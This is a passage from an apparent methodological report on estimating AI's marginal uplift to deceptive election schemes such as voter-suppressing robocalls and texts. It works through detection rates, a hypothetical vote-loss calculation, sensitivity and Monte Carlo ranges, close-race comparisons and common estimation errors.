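| 10% | 90% | 37% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 5% | 95% | 61% | 1.6 to 1 |

If monitoring was good, the analyst who expected ten schemes was almost certainly wrong, but if the chance of detection was only 5 per cent, both analysts can reasonably keep their views. People who disagree about whether the 2024 and 2026 elections disproved the warnings may therefore be disagreeing about the chance of detection, *d*.

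Nobody has measured *d*, but the two readings make different predictions about other records:

| Where to look | If there were few attempts | If there were few observers |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes made without AI | Observers still find about as many as before | These disappear from the record too |
| Complaints to hotlines | No increase | Steady or rising, while public reports fall |
| Places with active hotlines and local reporters | As quiet as anywhere else | More incidents than elsewhere |
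| Phone records, court files and company reports in later years | Few new cases | A stream of schemes that nobody noticed at the time |

The first row is the most useful because it doesn't require knowing *d*. If observers are equally likely to notice schemes with and without AI, weaker monitoring reduces both counts in the same proportion, so AI's share of the recorded schemes stays the same. If there are ten recorded schemes and none used AI, the true share of AI schemes is unlikely to exceed 26 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). If there is only one recorded scheme and it didn't use AI, the true share could be as high as 95 per cent.

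People still noticed and reported the deceptive texts in Fulton County in 2026, and officials responded within hours. This is weak evidence against the idea that nobody was watching. But Fulton is a large county that reporters follow closely, and an assessor can't infer much about AI's share from one case, even knowing how the sender wrote the texts.

The equal-detection assumption may also fail in either direction. Reporters were looking for deepfakes, so a cloned voice was probably more likely than a leaflet to make the news, while a tailored conversation in a private chat was probably less likely. The scarcity of reports is therefore much better evidence that senders didn't repeat the New Hampshire call on a large scale than that they didn't experiment with chatbots.

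Some senders may also have been able to use AI for deception and chosen not to. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a separate study from the one of the same title by Wack and colleagues, found that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to limit the legal and reputational consequences. Other accounts emphasise the quality of deepfakes or the cost of making and distributing them. If fear of consequences explains why few deceptive uses are on record, better models won't do much to change the behaviour of consultants who could lose clients. Hidden uses should appear mainly among people who expect to stay anonymous or out of reach of the courts, and observers are least likely to identify these senders.

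## Combining the parts into one estimate

The election record is consistent with anywhere from zero to dozens of AI-dependent schemes, so an assessor can't estimate uplift from it alone and also needs the evidence on reach, turnout, cost and persuasion. The worked example below combines these for one election in one state. It multiplies the number of schemes, the number of people each one reaches and the turnout effect, first without AI and then with it.

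The scheme is invented, but every input has the label it would have in a real assessment. "Measured" means the value comes from records or an experiment, "bounded" means evidence limits the value without determining it, and "assumed" means somebody had to choose it.

### One scheme, worked through

The baseline is a recorded call in a human voice. The dialling company's records show that 50,000 people heard it.

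| Input | Value | Label | Basis | Votes lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes without AI | 1 | Measured | Case records, which may miss others | |
| People reached | 50,000 | Measured | Call records | |
| Turnout effect | 1 percentage point | Bounded | A working value in a range from 0 to 3 | 500 |
| Extra messages with AI | 11% | Bounded | The most that free content can add when content is 10% of the budget | 555 |
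| Stronger effect with AI | One fifth larger | Assumed | No turnout experiment has compared AI-made and human-made lies | 666 |
| Extra schemes with AI | Twice as many | Assumed | Nobody has counted the newcomers | 1,332 |

The marginal uplift is 1,332 − 500 = 832 votes, and the total harm is about 2.7 times the baseline. The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table, where the numbers grow fastest. Without the two assumed inputs, the uplift would be at most 55 votes.

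### Where the 832 votes come from

AI raises the harm done by the original sender's scheme from 500 to 666 votes, so that sender accounts for 166 votes of the uplift. The other 666 votes, or 80 per cent of the uplift, come from a newcomer who would have done nothing without AI.

An assessor may also want to know how much of the uplift comes from each input. Reading these shares straight from the table is misleading because they depend on the order of the steps: doubling the number of schemes adds 666 votes as the last step but would add only 500 as the first. Murray and colleagues address this with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every possible order. When this method is applied to the logarithm of the harm, the number of schemes accounts for 71 per cent of the increase.

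Most of the estimate therefore comes from the newcomer, and it generously assumes that this person reaches as many people as an experienced sender. If the newcomer reached only a tenth as many, they would add 67 votes, and the total uplift would fall to 233.

A model from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) can make the assumption about newcomers less arbitrary. It compares the time novices would need to cause harm with the time they are willing to spend. Suppose 100 people in the state like the idea of a deceptive robocall. Without AI, the robocall takes 40 hours of work, and only one of them is willing to spend that long. If AI cuts the work to 25 hours and two people are willing to spend that long, the number of schemes doubles.

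An uplift trial could measure the hours, but it's much harder to find out how many people would spend 25 hours on an election offence, since few would answer a survey honestly. The model helps identify the missing evidence, but the doubling is still an assumption.

### Low and high values

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their values in the worked example.

| Input | Low value | High value | Uplift, in votes | Spread |
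|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of schemes with AI | 1 | 5 | 166 to 2,830 | 2,664 |
| Turnout effect without AI | 0 points | 3 points | 0 to 2,496 | 2,496 |
| Change in the turnout effect with AI | One fifth smaller | Half as large again | 388 to 1,165 | 777 |
| Extra messages with AI | None | 30% | 700 to 1,060 | 360 |
| People reached | 50,000 | 62,000 | 832 to 1,032 | 200 |

The low value for the change in the turnout effect allows for the possibility that an imitation attracts reporters and gets corrected sooner. The high value assumes that turnout responds to a conversation as strongly as attitudes do. The 30 per cent for extra messages is the upper limit calculated from Wohl and Burkman's costs. The 62,000 includes people who heard only part of the recording, in the same proportion as in Maryland. The limit of five schemes is a guess.

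The number of schemes produces the widest spread, but only by a small margin. If its high value were four instead of five, the turnout effect would produce a wider one. This kind of sensitivity analysis reflects the chosen ranges as well as the evidence.

The total stays at 2.7 times the baseline whether the turnout effect is 1 point or 3, but changing the number of schemes from one to five raises that ratio from 1.3 to 6.7. People who disagree about how much deceptive messages reduce turnout can therefore still agree on how much AI adds relative to the baseline, as long as they agree about newcomers.

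Cyber risk estimates have a similar weakness. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate AI's effects, their answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 1, while quantities have no such limit. But no single factor dominated across the nine modelled scenarios, so an assessor shouldn't expect newcomers to matter most in every case.

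Reach contributes little here only because the dialling company kept records. By contrast, reach varied widely in a study of Facebook posts about COVID vaccines. That study also combined persuasiveness with exposure, as the researcher Jennifer Allen explained to MIT Sloan. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more harmful per view, but differences in exposure almost entirely determined the total effect, according to the health research centre CIDRAP. More than 50 million users saw one unflagged newspaper story about a doctor who died after a vaccination, over six times the views of all the flagged posts together.

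#### Changing everything at once

With reach fixed at 50,000, the most extreme combinations of the other four inputs give uplifts of −300 and +13,125 votes. Neither is likely, because all four inputs would have to be at one end of their ranges.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every input thousands of times and records the results. A rougher version, which can be done in a spreadsheet, gives each of the four inputs a 50 per cent chance of its value in the worked example and a 25 per cent chance of each end of its range. With three possible values per input, there are 81 combinations. Weighted by these chances, the average uplift is about 1,450 votes, and the middle 80 per cent of the distribution runs from 0 to about 3,500. In about 4 per cent of cases, AI reduces the harm.

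Setting every input to its middle value gives 832, but the average is well above that because the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. Marginal uplift is a difference between expected harms, so the average is the better number to report if the assessor believes the weights.

This calculation treats the inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes the same simplification, but notes that more people can be expected to attempt an attack when it is more likely to work. If the number of schemes and the change in the turnout effect always rose and fell together, the average uplift here would rise from 1,450 to about 1,690 votes.

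### How attribution enters

Attribution has no row in either table because it acts on the number of schemes, through deterrence, and on their reach.

In the worked example, one newcomer starts a scheme. If fear of being traced stopped half of the people who would otherwise try, there would be only an even chance of this, so the expected number of schemes would be 1.5 and the uplift would be 499 votes instead of 832. An assessor who has already counted people who enter because AI makes them feel anonymous shouldn't add a separate multiplier for attribution, since that would count them twice.

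There is little evidence of how strong deterrence is. In Murray and colleagues' study, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of change. The reasons given included the risk of detection by law enforcement, but they came from language models playing the part of experts, so they don't show how real offenders behave.

Attribution affects reach only if investigators can stop a scheme while it is still running. Suppose each scheme sends its texts evenly over three days, and 666 votes are lost if nobody stops it. If a carrier traces and blocks the sender after one day, 222 votes are lost. If AI delays the block by a day, 444 are lost. The delay would make no difference for a robocall that is over in about an hour, like the one in New Hampshire.

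### Comparing the estimate with close races

In the 2026 midterms, the Democrat Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st congressional district by 317 votes (Nir and Singer, *Morning Digest*, 2026). Officials had counted more than 325,000 ballots by hand, according to MPR News' *Jake Johnson gives Democrats 260th U.S. House seat* (2026). Nothing suggests that anyone ran a deceptive scheme there, but the margin is a useful comparison for the estimate.

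To judge whether AI could have changed this result, the assessor should compare the margin with the net loss of votes both with and without AI. Showing that 832 is more than 317 is not enough, because some of the lost votes would have gone to the loser, and the scheme might have changed the result without AI.

| Share of lost votes that would have gone to the winner | Net loss without AI | Net loss with AI | Enough to overturn a margin of 317? |
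|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 266 | No |
| 80% | 300 | 799 | Only with AI |
| 90% | 400 | 1,066 | Yes, even without AI |

AI makes the difference only if between about 62 and 82 per cent of the lost votes would have gone to the winner. This also assumes that both schemes took place in the same district.

Most races aren't this close. The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*, an unofficial count, includes several House races with margins just under 2 per cent, or roughly 4,400 to 6,500 votes. The 1,332 lost votes in the worked example couldn't have changed any of these results, even if they had all come from one side. But Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) reports that four members of New Hampshire's state House won by one vote that year. A message that reached 100 people would be expected to prevent one vote, so a photocopied leaflet could have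 been enough to affect one of those results.

The comparison should use the lower bound of the estimate as well as the central estimate. In Canada, Cornwall and Kessler's central estimate exceeded the winning margin in six of the listed ridings, but their lower bound exceeded it in only three.

### What a national average hides

If the 832 votes were spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each district would lose about two, and almost no result would change. If they were all in Minnesota's 1st district, they would equal about a quarter of a per cent of the ballots there.

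An average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 500,000 people receive a message, of whom 10,000 speak a minority language. If the message lowers turnout by 5 points among those 10,000 and has no effect on anyone else, 500 fewer people vote. The average effect across all recipients is only 0.1 points, which most studies couldn't distinguish from zero. Even if the election result stays the same, the message has harmed that community by reducing its say.

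This is the best reason to take the group estimates by Kim and colleagues seriously. But an assessor who looks at 20 groups will probably find a large effect in one by chance. It's safer to name the groups in advance, based on whom the sender tried to reach, and to report the number of recipients in each group beside the effect.

### Errors that distort the estimate

Six errors can change the answer more than any reasonable disagreement about the inputs.

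| Error | How it shows | What it does to the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing AI with nothing | There is no figure for harm without AI | The uplift becomes 1,332 votes instead of 832 |
| Treating compliance as uplift | The evidence is a refusal rate, with no control group | A model that fulfils 95% of requests seems dangerous, although none of the inputs has changed |
| Applying an effect on the people exposed to everyone | Somebody has multiplied the effect by the whole electorate | With 325,000 voters, the baseline becomes 3,250 votes instead of 500 |
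| Counting a cost saving as harm | The result is a price or a percentage saved | A 99% cheaper recording looks like a huge increase in harm but pays for at most 11% more messages |
| Using one famous case as the baseline | Every baseline figure comes from the same scheme | The baseline becomes about 700 votes with Maryland's reach, or 2,500 with the early Canadian estimate |
| Freezing model capability at the test date | There is no model version or date | If a newer model makes the effect half as large again, the true uplift is 1,165 votes, but the estimate stays at 832 |

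It is easy to confuse compliance with uplift because most available tests don't measure uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviews the three main methods of safety evaluation, which are fixed benchmarks, ratings by outside annotators, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It concludes that these methods rarely measure how much a model adds to what people could do with conventional tools.

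Applying a percentage to everyone can distort the comparison figure as well as the estimate. Kim and colleagues compare their estimate of 4.7 million lost votes with Hillary Clinton's national lead over Donald Trump, which they give as 2 per cent, or 4.9 million votes. Her lead was about 2.9 million. The 4.9 million figure is roughly 2 per cent of all US adults, including those who didn't vote.

A model release in the middle of a study can also make it unclear which model the result describes. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, only 11 per cent of participants used the model that came out halfway through. If many more had used it, the result could have been an average of two different tools.

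### What to report

An assessor should report at least four things:

- **The range.** In the worked example, this is 0 to 3,500 votes with an average of 1,450, beside the baseline harm. The assessor should also say how likely the uplift is to be negative.
- **The inputs.** Each needs a value, a source and a label. Readers should also be able to see how much of the result depends on assumptions, which is 777 of the 832 votes here.
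- **The baseline date.** The report should give the date that its prices, rules and defences describe, and name the model versions behind any figures for AI.
- **The finding that would change the conclusion.** This should be something a later investigator could look for, with a number attached.

The baseline date matters most when assessing a series of new models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing a new model only with those already available, because the total risk can then grow quickly while each step looks acceptable. If five successive releases each increase the harm by 10 per cent, the total rises by 61 per cent. Assessors can avoid this problem by reporting the uplift over both the previous model and no generative AI.

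The assessor should also describe what AI changed in the sender's work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that regulators and designers usually don't make a single yes-or-no decision based on whether uplift exists. An election office can do more with the finding that AI replaced a translator than with a total number of votes.

In the worked example, the conclusion depends mainly on whether half of the senders are newcomers. Investigators could check this by finding out whether the next ten senders they identify could have run a similar scheme without AI. If half of all senders were newcomers, and investigators were as likely to identify them as other senders, the chance of finding no newcomers among ten would be about one in 1,000. Finding none would therefore be a good reason to drop the doubling, which would reduce the uplift to 166 votes.
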